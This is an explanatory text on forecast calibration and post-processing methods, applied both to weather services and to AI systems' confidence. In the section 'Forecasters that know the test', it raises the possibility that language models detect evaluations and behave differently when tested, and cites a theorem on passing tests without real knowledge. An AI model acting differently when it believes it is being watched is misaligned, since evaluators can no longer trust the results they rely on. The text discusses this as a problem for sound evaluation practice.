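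*Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) also describes a method called "perfect prog", which fits the formula to observations alone. For example, it might relate observed humidity to observed rain, then apply that relation to the humidity the model forecasts, as if the model were perfect. The method needs no archive of forecasts, so it still works when the service changes models, but it can't correct a model's own errors.

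An ensemble has a spread as well as a mean, and ensemble regression corrects both. The corrected forecast is a bell curve with

mean = a + b × m

variance = c + d × s²,

where m is the ensemble's mean and s its standard deviation. The forecaster usually chooses the four numbers that give the best CRPS on past forecasts. Suppose they are a = 0.5, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 1.5. If the ensemble's mean is 20°C and its standard deviation is 1°C, the corrected curve has a mean of 20.5°C and a variance of 2.5. Its 90% range runs from 17.9°C to 23.1°C, compared with 18.4°C to 21.6°C before correction. If d came out as zero, the spread would contain no information about the likely error, and every forecast would get the same width.

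These methods also work on AI weather models. *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (2025) reports that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology applied its existing system, without modification, to an AI model from ECMWF, and accuracy improved about as much as it does for physics-based models. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) found the same for an AI ensemble's temperature forecasts in the UK, using ensemble regression fitted to a single month of data. When they averaged corrected forecasts from two models, correcting the average improved it further. An average of calibrated probabilities may not be calibrated, so a developer who averages several AI systems' confidence should check the average's calibration separately.

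### Reforecasts

A better model can make the issued forecast worse. Suppose the weather service introduces a model with a finer grid that represents the valley properly. The old correction still subtracts 2°C, so the issued forecasts are 2°C too cold. If the service re-estimates the correction each day from the past 30 days, 20 of those days still come from the old model ten days after the change, and the correction is still −1.3°C. Vannitsem and colleagues report that corrections often suffer such temporary deterioration after a model change.

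Reforecasts avoid the delay. The service runs the new model on past dates, starting each run from the weather at that time, and compares the results with what happened. It thus learns the model's typical errors before issuing forecasts from it. In the earlier example of a model that computes lower humidity, reforecasts would show how often rain follows each humidity value the new model computes.

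*Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) credits the idea of reforecasting to a 2006 paper by Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen. ECMWF and the US National Weather Service each produce hundreds of reforecasts a week, according to *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (2019). To save computing time, ECMWF has used small ensembles for them, which *Deep Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2020) describes as ten members plus one unperturbed run. Reforecasts still take computing time that a service could use for a finer grid.

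### Rerunning a new AI model on old cases

When an AI developer replaces a model, the equivalent is to run the new one on an archive of dated cases with known outcomes and fit a new correction before release. But the new model may have trained on those cases. Suppose it gets 95% of the archived questions right, partly because it has seen the answers, but only 80% of new ones. A correction fitted to the archive would make its average confidence 95%, which is 15 points too high for the new questions users ask.

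AI weather models have this problem too. Most were trained on data from 1979 to the late 2010s, so *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) uses 2019–2024 as its main test period for forecasts of the Indian monsoon. The rainy season starts only once a year, which leaves six cases for each place. To get more, the study adds 1965–1978, but forecasts for those years start from less accurate estimates of the weather because the period predates satellite observations.

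Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, used the same early years to check a system that sent monsoon forecasts to 38 million Indian farmers in 2025. The system combines two AI models with a statistical one. Its probabilities were well calibrated both in 2000–2024, which overlaps the AI models' training data, and in 1965–1978. It outperformed the statistical model alone by less in the early period. That could be because the AI models had trained on many of the later years or because the data used to start the early forecasts were worse, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

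According to *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), only live forecasts and years after the training period are fully unseen, and evaluators should heavily discount scores from training years. A new country doesn't provide unseen cases for a model trained on the whole globe. The same applies to a language model trained on much of the public internet, so its developer needs questions written after the training data ends or private cases kept out of training. If the model can search the web, the developer must also block pages published after each case's date. The answer key has to match that date too, because the right answer to a tax question was different in February than in April.

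A new version needs this test even if its design hasn't changed. *Training on the Future* (2026) tested a neural network that forecasts time series, using two sets of training choices. On one dataset, the error was five times larger with one set than with the other. The study also found that correction can reverse a ranking. On another dataset, the network had a smaller error than a simpler model (1.14 compared with 1.53), but the simpler model did better once both had a correction that kept learning from outcomes. A developer choosing between two new models should therefore compare them after correction.

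### Seasonal forecasts in a warming climate

Reforecasts show a model's errors in past conditions, which may differ from present ones. The International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) had this problem with its seasonal forecasts. For each three-month season, it gave the probabilities of below-normal, near-normal and above-normal temperatures. Each category had occurred a third of the time over a past 30-year period, such as 1971–2000.

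Barnston, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, checked the forecasts from late 1997 to 2008. The results for temperature in the tropics, with forecasts issued half a month ahead, were:

| Category | Average forecast probability | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Above normal | 43% | 68% |
| Near normal | 34% | 22% |
| Below normal | 23% | 10% |

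On the reliability diagram, the line for above-normal temperatures had almost the correct slope (0.97) but lay about 25 percentage points too high. The forecasts therefore correctly reflected differences between seasons and places but underestimated how common warm seasons had become. Adding 25 points to every probability would have fixed most of the error.

The forecasts still appeared skilful because their Brier score for above-normal temperatures was 0.273, about 20% better than the 0.341 for always forecasting one-third. But always forecasting 68%, the observed frequency, would have scored 0.68 × 0.32, or 0.218. Nobody knew that frequency in advance, but the comparison shows how much an outdated base rate can inflate a skill score.

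Barnston and colleagues attribute the error partly to computer models that used fixed, outdated greenhouse gas concentrations. The forecasters knew about the cold bias from an earlier evaluation and adjusted for it. They also reduced strong probabilities, because the models were overconfident about differences between seasons. This second correction improved the slope from 0.51 to 0.97, but it lowered the probabilities for above-normal temperatures by more than the first had raised them. The forecasters issued an average of 43%, which was further from the observed frequency than the models' 48%. A developer who lowers an AI system's confidence uniformly can likewise increase the error in cases where confidence was already too low.

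The institute could have used a more recent base rate. Using ten years of data instead of 30 raises the standard error of a one-third frequency at a single place from about 9 percentage points to 15, but that increase is much smaller than the rise from 33% to 68%. For rain, which had no such general trend, the longer record was the better choice. Barnston and colleagues also suggest extending the recent trend, though they consider this riskier.

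A forecaster can sometimes update a base rate using only what has already happened. In one part of India, at about 18°N, the monsoon has a 9% chance of starting in the week after 26 June, based on the historical record. If it hasn't started by 26 June, the years with earlier starts become irrelevant, and Aitken and colleagues calculate that the chance rises to 42%.

### How much of the past to use

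The same choice between long and recent records arises for any correction. Suppose a forecaster estimates a model's bias by averaging its last n daily errors. Random scatter gives each error a standard deviation of σ, and the true bias drifts by δ a day. The average then has a variance of σ²/n and lags behind the current bias by about δn/2, so

expected squared error ≈ σ²/n + (δn/2)²,

which is smallest when n = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3).

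If the scatter is 3°C and the bias drifts by 0.02°C a day, the best record length is about 36 days. If the drift is ten times slower, the best length is about 165 days. If the scatter doubles and the drift stays at 0.02°C a day, it is about 56 days.

Meteorologists' choices follow this pattern. Records of 20 to 40 days are common in ensemble regression. For temperature, *Vine copula based post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* (2018) used 40 days for forecasts one day ahead and 200 for forecasts ten days ahead, where errors are larger. Rain needs much longer records because dry days provide little information about how much rain falls on wet ones. *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022) used 1,816 days for rain and 365 for wind.

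For an AI system, the best length depends on how many outcomes the developer receives. Suppose 80% of the answers given at a certain confidence are right, and this accuracy drifts by 0.1 percentage points a day. The formula gives 68 days with one graded answer a day and 15 days with 100 a day, so more feedback lets the developer adapt faster and more precisely.

No single memory length suits all conditions. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) found that a much shorter memory worked best on electricity data during a lockdown than before or after it. Its proposed method runs corrections with several memory lengths side by side and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. Fast adaptation is less useful when outcomes are delayed, because they reflect older conditions by the time they arrive. *Training on the Future* found that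 the best learning rate fell as the delay grew.

### Temperature scaling and label-shift correction

Temperature scaling, the simple correction that Guo and colleagues applied to neural networks, has nothing to do with the weather. It adjusts all of a model's probabilities with one number, T. For a yes-or-no probability,

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T).

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence by dividing its logits by a number T. With T = 2, a 95% probability on a yes-or-no question becomes 81%, and 80% becomes 67%. The developer chooses the T that gives the best score on questions with known answers. This method assumes that new questions need the same adjustment. Ovadia and colleagues found that this assumption may not hold under distribution shift.

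Temperature scaling also can't correct every error. It moves yes-or-no probabilities towards or away from 50%, but never across it. If a forecaster gave above-normal temperatures a 43% chance every season, no value of T could raise that to the observed frequency of 68%.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models that choose from a list of options, such as the topic of a news story. Extra training followed by temperature scaling reduced calibration error on shifted tests from 0.289 to 0.087. The developer therefore shouldn't reject temperature scaling just because it lacks a guarantee, although this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the scaling and how much from the training.

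Label-shift correction adjusts for a new base rate, as in the example of the fraud detector:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds) / (old prior odds).

Suppose a detector was trained on messages of which half were urgent, and it gives a new message a 0.8 chance of being urgent, or odds of 4 to 1. In use, only 20% of messages are urgent, so the prior odds have fallen from 1 to 0.25. Scaling the detector's odds by the same factor gives 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the corrected confidence is 0.5.

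The developer may not know the new base rate, but can estimate it without knowing which messages are urgent. Suppose that in testing the detector flagged 90% of urgent messages and 10% of the others. If the base rate in use is π, the share it flags will be

0.9π + 0.1(1 − π).

If it flags 26% of messages, π must be 0.2.

Counting predictions is also a good way to detect such a shift. Saeed and colleagues compared how often each category was predicted in each window of 50 cases with its usual frequency. This test detected 95–99% of base-rate shifts that detectors based on confidence or input content missed.

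The correction assumes that urgent and non-urgent messages each look the same as before. If customers start to describe emergencies differently and the detector flags only half of them, it will flag 18% of messages. The developer will estimate a base rate of 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the correction will lower a confidence of 0.8 to 0.31. Even correcting with the true base rate may not be enough, as Cao found with predictions of gpt-5-mini's successes.

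### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a range, or a set of possible answers, that contains the truth at a chosen rate. Suppose a forecaster has 99 past forecasts and sorts their errors by size. To make a 90% range, the forecaster adds the 90th smallest error to the next forecast and subtracts it from the same forecast. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are ranked. The true value therefore has a 90% chance of falling within the range.

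This argument works without a bell curve or even a good model, since a bad model just gets wide ranges. But it fails under distribution shift because it requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change any probabilities.

Saeed and colleagues let their models answer only when the conformal set contained a single option, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among those answers. The models exceeded that rate in between 9 and 14 of 27 tests. Shift explains only part of this, because conformal prediction limits how often sets of all sizes, taken together, miss the truth, not how often single-option sets do. The researchers also tried a threshold on a learned risk score, which they had tested against the 10% target on separate data. With this method, the models exceeded the target in 3 to 5 tests.

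Adaptive conformal prediction learns from outcomes as they arrive. In a simple version, the forecaster adds some padding to both ends of each range and updates it after every outcome:

new padding = old padding + η × (miss − α).

Here miss is 1 if the truth fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, α is the intended share of misses, and η sets the speed of adjustment. For a 90% range with η = 0.5°C, a miss adds 0.45°C to each end and a hit removes 0.05°C, so nine hits cancel one miss. Adding up the updates over T forecasts gives

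share of misses = α + (final padding − initial padding) / (ηT).

If the padding has grown by 2°C after 200 forecasts, the share of misses is 0.10 + 2/100, or 12%. As long as the padding stays within limits, the second term shrinks towards zero over time, so the share of misses approaches 10%. This holds even under concept shift, because the proof doesn't depend on where the outcomes come from.

However, the guarantee applies only to how often the ranges contain the truth. A forecaster could achieve 90% by giving a range that includes every possible temperature on nine days out of ten and an impossible range on the tenth, so an evaluator still needs a proper score.

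### The June 2026 study of AI weather ensembles

In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) applied the adaptive method to three ensembles: GenCast, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM, which combines AI with physical equations. They tested worldwide temperature and rain forecasts from 2022 to 2024, with a separate correction for each place, variable and lead time. For forecasts five days ahead, the correction could use only outcomes of forecasts issued at least five days earlier.

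The original ranges were mostly too narrow, partly because the ensembles were small. AIFS-ENS had 25 members, and with a common method of interpolating between members, a 90% range from even a perfect ensemble of that size would contain the outcome only about 83% of the time. The correction brought average coverage within one percentage point of the target within days. The CRPS hardly changed, so the correction hadn't just made the ranges too wide to be useful. Ensemble regression improved coverage less, but Asch and colleagues fitted it to only the latest 30 days and acknowledge that a more careful version might do better.

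Coverage was worse for extremes in all three ensembles. The correction improved coverage of temperature extremes but did not bring it to the target, and it barely helped with heavy rain. Asch and colleagues conclude that the models misrepresent the likelihood of extremes.

That conclusion is too strong for this test, because the researchers defined an extreme day as one when the observed value was above the 95th percentile for the place and date. Selecting days by outcome can make even an ideal forecaster look overconfident, a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. In the storm-surge example, an ideal forecaster's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time overall, but only about 60% of the time when the surge is among the highest 5%. The effect is smaller for more accurate forecasts, and the study doesn't separate it from real overconfidence. The researchers could separate the two by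 instead selecting days on which the ensemble had forecast a high chance of extreme weather.

### Why average coverage can hide failures

Coverage can also fail in conditions that a forecaster recognises beforehand. Suppose 80% of days are calm and 20% are stormy. If a method's 90% ranges contain the truth on 95% of calm days and 70% of stormy ones, overall coverage is exactly 90%, even though the ranges are least reliable on stormy days, when users most need them.

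The adaptive method can make this worse, because it responds only to past outcomes. With the settings above, 30 hits in a row during calm weather remove 1.5°C of padding from each end, so the ranges may be narrowest just before a storm. The correction by Asch and colleagues gives the right coverage over time at each place, but not in each kind of weather.

A forecaster can keep separate padding for days with a storm warning, but the padding for each group of days can then be updated only from that group's outcomes. If there are ten storm-warning days a year, their padding gets only ten updates. A developer who wants reliable ranges for a rare kind of legal question also has to wait for the answers to enough of those questions.

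### Which shifts need new outcomes

| What changed | Correction | New outcomes needed? | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs (covariate shift) | Reweight test results to match the new mix | No | Accuracy at each confidence level within each stratum |
| Base rate (label shift) | Multiply the odds by the change in prior odds | No | What cases with and without the event look like |
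| The model | Rerun it on archived cases it hasn't trained on | No | The relationship between inputs and outcomes since the archive |
| Relationship between inputs and outcomes (concept shift) | Refit the correction, or adapt it continuously | Usually | The new relationship, for long enough to learn it |

Under concept shift, a developer can lower the system's confidence on the affected questions at once only if they know what has changed, such as a tax rule. Without outcomes, they still have to guess how much to lower it. Haupt and colleagues explain that common corrections to climate projections also rely on an assumption, that a model's errors will be the same in the future climate as in the past.

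A developer without outcomes also can't always tell which row of the table applies. Suppose the share of messages that the detector flags rises from 26% to 34%. If this is label shift, the base rate has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, and the share of flagged messages that are urgent has risen from 69% to 79%. But the false alarm rate may instead have doubled from 10% to 20% with the base rate still at 0.2, in which case that share has fallen to 53%. The developer would need to raise confidence in the first case and lower it in the second, but the flagged total is the same in both. Checking about 50 randomly chosen flagged messages would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart.

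## Whether weather methods carry over to general AI systems

Weather services can repair a correction after conditions change because the outcome of tonight's forecast arrives tomorrow. Weather has other features that make its probabilities easy to check, and AI systems are used in settings that may lack them. The argument for applying meteorologists' methods to AI in general therefore rests on six premises:

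1. Outcomes arrive soon, and someone other than the forecaster records them.
2. Similar cases recur.
3. The forecast doesn't change the outcome.
4. Nobody chooses the cases in order to defeat the forecaster.
5. The forecaster behaves the same way when tested as in use.
6. Physical law limits how far conditions can shift.

If all six conditions held for an AI system, its developer could check its confidence much as Sangster and Manker checked rain forecasts. In practice, whether they hold depends on how the system is used. The table gives a rough judgement for four uses. A dated forecast is a prediction of whether an event will happen by a fixed day.

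| Premise | Code checked by tests | Dated forecasts | Medical diagnosis | Open-ended advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, independent outcomes | Yes | Yes, if the date is near | Partly | No |
| Similar cases recur | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Forecast doesn't change the outcome | Yes | Mostly | Often not | No |
| No hostile inputs | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | No, if anyone can use it |
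| Same behaviour when tested | Uncertain | Yes, if scored live | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Limits on shift | No | No | Partly | No |

### Prompt and independent outcomes

Software tests are the closest equivalent to a rain gauge, because a developer can run them within seconds of a model writing code. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) used correctness results of this kind to adjust the stated confidence of a pool of language models as they worked. The method sorts each model's answers into three bands of confidence. In each band, it keeps running averages of accuracy and stated confidence, and it multiplies new stated confidence by the ratio of average accuracy to average confidence. If a model has been right 60% of the time where its confidence averaged 90%, the ratio is 0.67, and its next 90% becomes 60%. The averages give recent answers the most weight, with an effective memory of about 25 answers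 per band.

In both tests where the programming tasks changed, this method had a lower ECE than five other methods given the same outcomes. When question-answering tasks changed, it had a lower ECE than four of the five, and the comparison with the fifth was inconclusive. The correction was badly needed on one set of programming tasks, where models with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate. These results are good evidence that continuous verification works for AI when outcomes are known quickly.

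Test results, like rain gauge readings, measure less than people care about. A gauge covers one point in a city, and a program may pass every test and still have a security hole. The test record also isn't independent if the same model wrote the tests. Confidence that is calibrated for "passes these tests" is still useful, as long as nobody reads it as confidence that the program is safe.

Dated forecasts have clear outcomes too, which is why forecasting contests can score them, but some of those outcomes arrive too late. Developers can't use a prediction about 2035 to check a model's calibration until long after they have replaced the model. In medicine, a biopsy may settle a diagnosis within weeks, but a doctor who has seen the AI's score may order different tests or read a borderline result differently.

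Open-ended advice often has no outcome that anyone could record. If a model advises someone to leave a job, nobody will see how staying would have turned out. A developer can still check factual claims within the advice, such as the length of the notice period, but good calibration on those claims is weak evidence that the recommendation was sound.

### Similar cases

Dawid points out that calibration doesn't require repeated trials under constant conditions. No two days have the same weather, but the evaluator groups days by their forecast, so a January day with a 30% forecast counts together with a July day with the same forecast.

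That answers the objection for judging past forecasts. Relying on the record for the next forecast also requires the next case to resemble the old ones in how often the forecaster is right. Fronts and showers return every year, and a coding assistant handles the same kinds of bug thousands of times. A family dispute that involves the laws of three countries may have no close precedent. The developer can put it in a broad stratum such as family law, but the broader the stratum, the less its record shows about this question. People may also misjudge which questions are alike for a model, as Grimbly's comparison of English and African languages showed.

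### When confidence changes the outcome

Weather forecasts don't change the weather. Storm warnings do change how many people get hurt, but meteorologists check the forecast against the storm rather than the injuries, so this doesn't affect verification. An AI system's confidence can lead someone to act in a way that changes the outcome it predicted, which researchers call a performative prediction.

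Predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest are an extreme case. Many patients who reach hospital remain in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it because recovery looks unlikely, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the prediction was right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,497 such patients. For 1,429 of them (57%), a decision to limit treatment or a fatal complication made it impossible to observe whether they would otherwise have recovered.

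A wrong prediction can look perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 5% chance of recovery, when 20% would recover with continued treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment from 75 of them because of the low scores, and all 75 die. Five of the other 25 recover. The overall recovery rate is exactly the 5% that the model predicted, although its predictions may have led to 15 deaths.

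When a forecast can affect the outcome, one option is to forecast the outcome under a stated action, such as the chance of recovery if treatment continues. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a correct forecast may not exist in this setting, and that suitable conditional forecasts solve this problem. It also proves that, even with such conditional forecasts, the usual proper scores generally fail to elicit the correct forecast.

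Evaluators of conditional forecasts also lack data, because the outcome under continued treatment is unknown for most of these patients. To fill this gap, Shen and colleagues used three to five experts' estimates of each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Models that were about equally good at ranking the patients with known outcomes could give very different probabilities for the rest. Training a model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. Since the experts may be wrong, comparing a model's forecasts with their estimates can show where the two disagree but not which is right.

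### When only some outcomes are seen

Even if confidence leaves the outcome alone, it can determine whether anyone observes it. Companies often let an AI system decide the cases it is sure about and send the others to a person. According to *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), the system should decide alone when its calibrated confidence exceeds

1 − (cost of a review) / (cost of an error).

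The same rule gives the cut-offs of 50% and 75% for the two users who had to decide which of a model's answers to check.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 insurance claims, 800 with 95% confidence and 200 with 60% confidence. Reviewers check only the 200 and find that 120 were decided correctly, so the 60% confidence is calibrated. If only 85% of the unchecked 800 are correct, they contain 120 errors instead of the 40 implied by the stated confidence, and nobody could tell from the review records.

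The record may also be misleading about the cases that were reviewed because of low confidence. If the reviewers correct all 80 errors and the company stores only final decisions, the system will appear to have been right about every case in the 60% group. A developer who recalibrates on that record will raise the system's confidence in the cases that needed review.

Armstrong's results for changing tasks also depended on feedback about whether each model's answer was right. If the program that combines the answers gets this feedback only for the model it chose, most of its evidence for future corrections will be about the models it already relies on.

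Lenders have the opposite gap in their data, because they see repayments only from applicants whose scores were high enough. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, use a small example to prove that retraining on such outcomes can make a model as wrong as its form allows. Every applicant in the example would repay, and their behaviour never changes, but the model rejects nine in ten, so the lender sees repayments only from the other tenth. In this model, a higher score for one group means a lower score for the other, so retraining on those repayments pushes the rejected group's predicted chance of repaying as low as the model allows. Trained on all the outcomes, the model would have given both groups a 50% chance of repaying.

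Selection can also reverse the meaning of a warning sign. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and 50 of them have a heart disease that an ECG can't show. Doctors use symptoms to decide which of these patients need an invasive test, and they test 45 of the 50 with the disease and 45 of the 950 without it. Half of the tested patients with normal ECGs have the disease. Doctors also test everyone with an abnormal ECG, and 20% of those patients have it. A model trained only on the tested patients' ECGs and results will learn that a normal ECG is the more dangerous sign, even though only 5 of the 910 untested patients, who all have normal ECGs, are ill.

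Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a similar pattern in hospital data. They trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone an invasive heart test, to predict which of them would need a stent or bypass. The models' AUROC was 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients, but 0.38 to 0.48 when predicting serious heart problems within 30 days among untested patients. An AUROC below 0.5 means that higher scores tended to go to patients at lower risk.

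The two ranges are for different outcomes, and both measure ranking, not calibration. But a model trained on a type of heart attack that usually shows on an ECG scored 0.71 on the same untested patients and the same 30-day outcome, so the change of outcome can't explain the reversal by itself. In simulations, reweighting the tested patients by their ECGs didn't prevent the reversal, because the doctors had also used symptoms that weren't in the model's data to decide whom to test. Reweighting by the true chance of being tested did prevent it, but developers seldom know that chance.

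*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) presents a method for evaluating a model before release when conditions shift and some outcomes are hidden. The method applies where recorded features determine which outcomes are visible. The paper also notes that hidden outcomes can look like concept shift, because the relationship between inputs and outcomes may seem to have changed when only the selection of visible outcomes has.

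The most direct remedy is to check some outcomes regardless of confidence. Reviewing a random 100 of the 800 unreviewed insurance decisions would usually reveal a ten-point gap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people keep reviewing ordinary cases as well as flagged and borderline ones, because two automated checkers can make the same mistake and raise no flag.

Good confidence scores can also help estimate the unseen errors. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested this on medical records where researchers could measure the errors remaining among unreviewed patients. A calibrated score tracked those errors closely, while the language model's own stated confidence led to overestimates. Reviewers relying on the stated confidence would have had to check 84% of the patients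 before the estimated error fell below 5%, 21 percentage points more than necessary. Calibrating the score still required reviewed cases, so the method reduces the need for outcomes but doesn't remove it.

### Hostile users and guaranteed calibration

The weather doesn't react to forecasts, but a fraudster can reword a message until a detector gives it a low score, which raises the share of fraud among low-scoring messages. The detector's record with ordinary users doesn't show how reliable its scores will be against such fraudsters. Two mathematical results seem to solve this problem because they guarantee calibration without assuming that past conditions will continue.

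The first is the theorem about coherent forecasters that Dawid proved in 1982. Such a forecaster gives a probability of rain each day and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. An evaluator then picks a set of days by any rule that uses only what was known before each day's outcome. Let p be the share of those days on which it rained and π the average forecast for them. As the number of chosen days grows without limit,

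p − π → 0

with probability 1, according to the forecaster's own beliefs. The reason is that a coherent forecaster expects the difference between outcome and forecast to average zero each day, whatever has happened so far. The differences behave like winnings from a series of fair bets, and their average shrinks towards zero.

The rule can't use the outcomes, for the same reason as in the forecaster's dilemma. If an evaluator chose only dry days, p would be zero whatever the forecasts were.

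The theorem describes only what the forecaster believes. It also creates a paradox, because a forecaster who is certain of being calibrated in the long run can't coherently treat a bad record as a reason to recalibrate. Dawid argued that forecasters should treat their own probabilities like a computer program for medical diagnosis, which people use tentatively and modify or discard once it clearly conflicts with reality.

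*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that any coherent forecaster's certainty of being well calibrated can be misplaced. An opponent who controlled the weather could make the chance of rain depend on the forecast, for example by setting it to 80% whenever the forecast is 30%. It would then rain after about 80% of the 30% forecasts, however long the record.

The second result gets around such opponents by letting the forecaster randomise. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that this can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as desired, for any sequence of outcomes. A forecaster who doesn't randomise can't do this. Suppose the opponent can work out each day's forecast and makes it rain only if the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points. If the forecaster instead chooses at random between,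 say, 45% and 55%, and the opponent doesn't know which number will come up, the 45% days and the 55% days get about the same mix of weather. If it rains more often than about half the time, the forecaster moves both numbers up.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against nature. The forecaster's loss is the reliability term of the Brier score, and forecasts come in fixed steps, such as whole percentages. If nature had to announce its strategy, including any random elements, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest step. With small steps and enough days, the expected loss would be tiny. The minimax theorem, which applies to two-player games in which one side's loss is the other's gain, then implies that the forecaster has a single randomised strategy that does as well against every strategy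 of nature, without any knowledge of meteorology.

This is also why the guarantee is less useful than it seems. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second, whose forecasts have no resolution, has a score of 0.25. A strategy that guarantees calibration may produce forecasts like the second forecaster's, and anyone who follows it has to ignore whatever they know about the weather.

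Foster and Hart also found a way to improve forecasts without that sacrifice. The forecaster replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain after earlier forecasts of the same value. If it has rained on 40% of the days given a 70% forecast, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by the size of the reliability term, for any sequence of outcomes. The new forecasts may still be miscalibrated, but a second, randomised method achieves the same gain and also guarantees calibration. Both methods rely on how the forecaster has sorted the days, and neither can be counted on to improve that sorting. If fraudsters have learned to make their messages score the same as honest ones, the corrected forecast will only be the rate of fraud among messages with that score.

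The guarantee also doesn't cover the next case. The forecaster who always says 50% is still wrong on a day when rain is certain, despite a perfect calibration record. A long record can also hide a serious failure. If a tax law changes and a model gives 1,000 wrong answers in a row at 95% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy over a million answers at that confidence widens by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Foster and Vohra describe calibration as a guarantee about looking back from a distant point in the future. Adaptive conformal ranges have the same limitation.

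The theorem makes three of the premises unnecessary for long-run calibration. Cases needn't recur, inputs may come from an opponent, and conditions can shift without limit. But it requires prompt outcomes, since the forecaster has to learn from each one. It also assumes that the opponent can't see the forecaster's current random choice. A fraudster who can try drafts on the detector and send only those with low scores violates this assumption, because they see each score before deciding what to send.

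*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) applies related methods to the third premise. It proves that a developer can find predictions that pass a chosen set of calibration checks even if the predictions change the outcomes. It also constructs a case in which predictions pass extremely demanding checks but explain none of the variation in outcomes. Such predictions can be calibrated because of the harm they do, like the 5% forecasts for cardiac-arrest patients.

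### Forecasters that know the test

Weather services verify the same probabilities they issue to the public, so forecasters have no separate test to recognise. AI developers usually test a model on prepared questions before release. Researchers have found that language models can sometimes tell such tests from ordinary use. If a model states its confidence more cautiously when it detects a test, the results won't reflect how it behaves with users.

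Theory also gives a reason for caution. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a theorem that Alvaro Sandroni published in 2003. It applies to any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and would almost always pass a forecaster who knew the true probabilities. Someone who knows the test but nothing about the events can also pass it with high probability, whatever happens. The theorem shows that this is possible, but not that language models do it.

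Two later results make it matter less in practice. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which is computationally hard. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that a test comparing two forecasters can identify the better one, provided that one of them knows the true probabilities. Their result favours comparing an AI system with another good forecaster over grading it pass or fail on its own, although the comparison can mislead if neither gives probabilities close to the true ones.

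For dated forecasts, a developer can avoid most of the problem by scoring the forecasts that users receive. A user's question about next month's election is the same whether or not someone plans to grade the answer. A company can likewise test the programs that a model writes in its daily work. Open-ended advice has no comparable outcome to score.

### Physical law and the verification of AI weather models

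Physical laws limit how much the weather can surprise forecasters, since the atmosphere can't create energy or set air in motion without a force. No comparable laws limit what people ask a language model. A new programming library or tax can appear overnight and change the right answers. Medicine is an intermediate case, because human bodies change slowly but treatments and diseases can change fast.

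AI weather models forecast well without containing the equations of physics, so one might doubt that physical law is what makes weather verification work. *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) examines what the absence of those equations means for verification. The paper grew out of a June 2024 workshop in Reading for weather forecasters, verification specialists and AI researchers.

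Weather obeys physical balances such as the conservation of mass, and developers build these into physics-based models. If such a model violates one, they know its design or code contains a mistake. An AI model can only learn the balances from its training data, so nothing guarantees that its forecasts respect them. An evaluator can check whether they hold in particular cases, but has less reason to expect the same result in other cases.

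AI weather models generally predicted the track of Storm Ciarán in November 2023 correctly but underestimated the strength of its winds. Storms that form in a similar way are common in the training data, so unfamiliar conditions probably don't explain the error. Bröcker and colleagues regard it as an open question how AI models perform on storms with very unusual dynamics.

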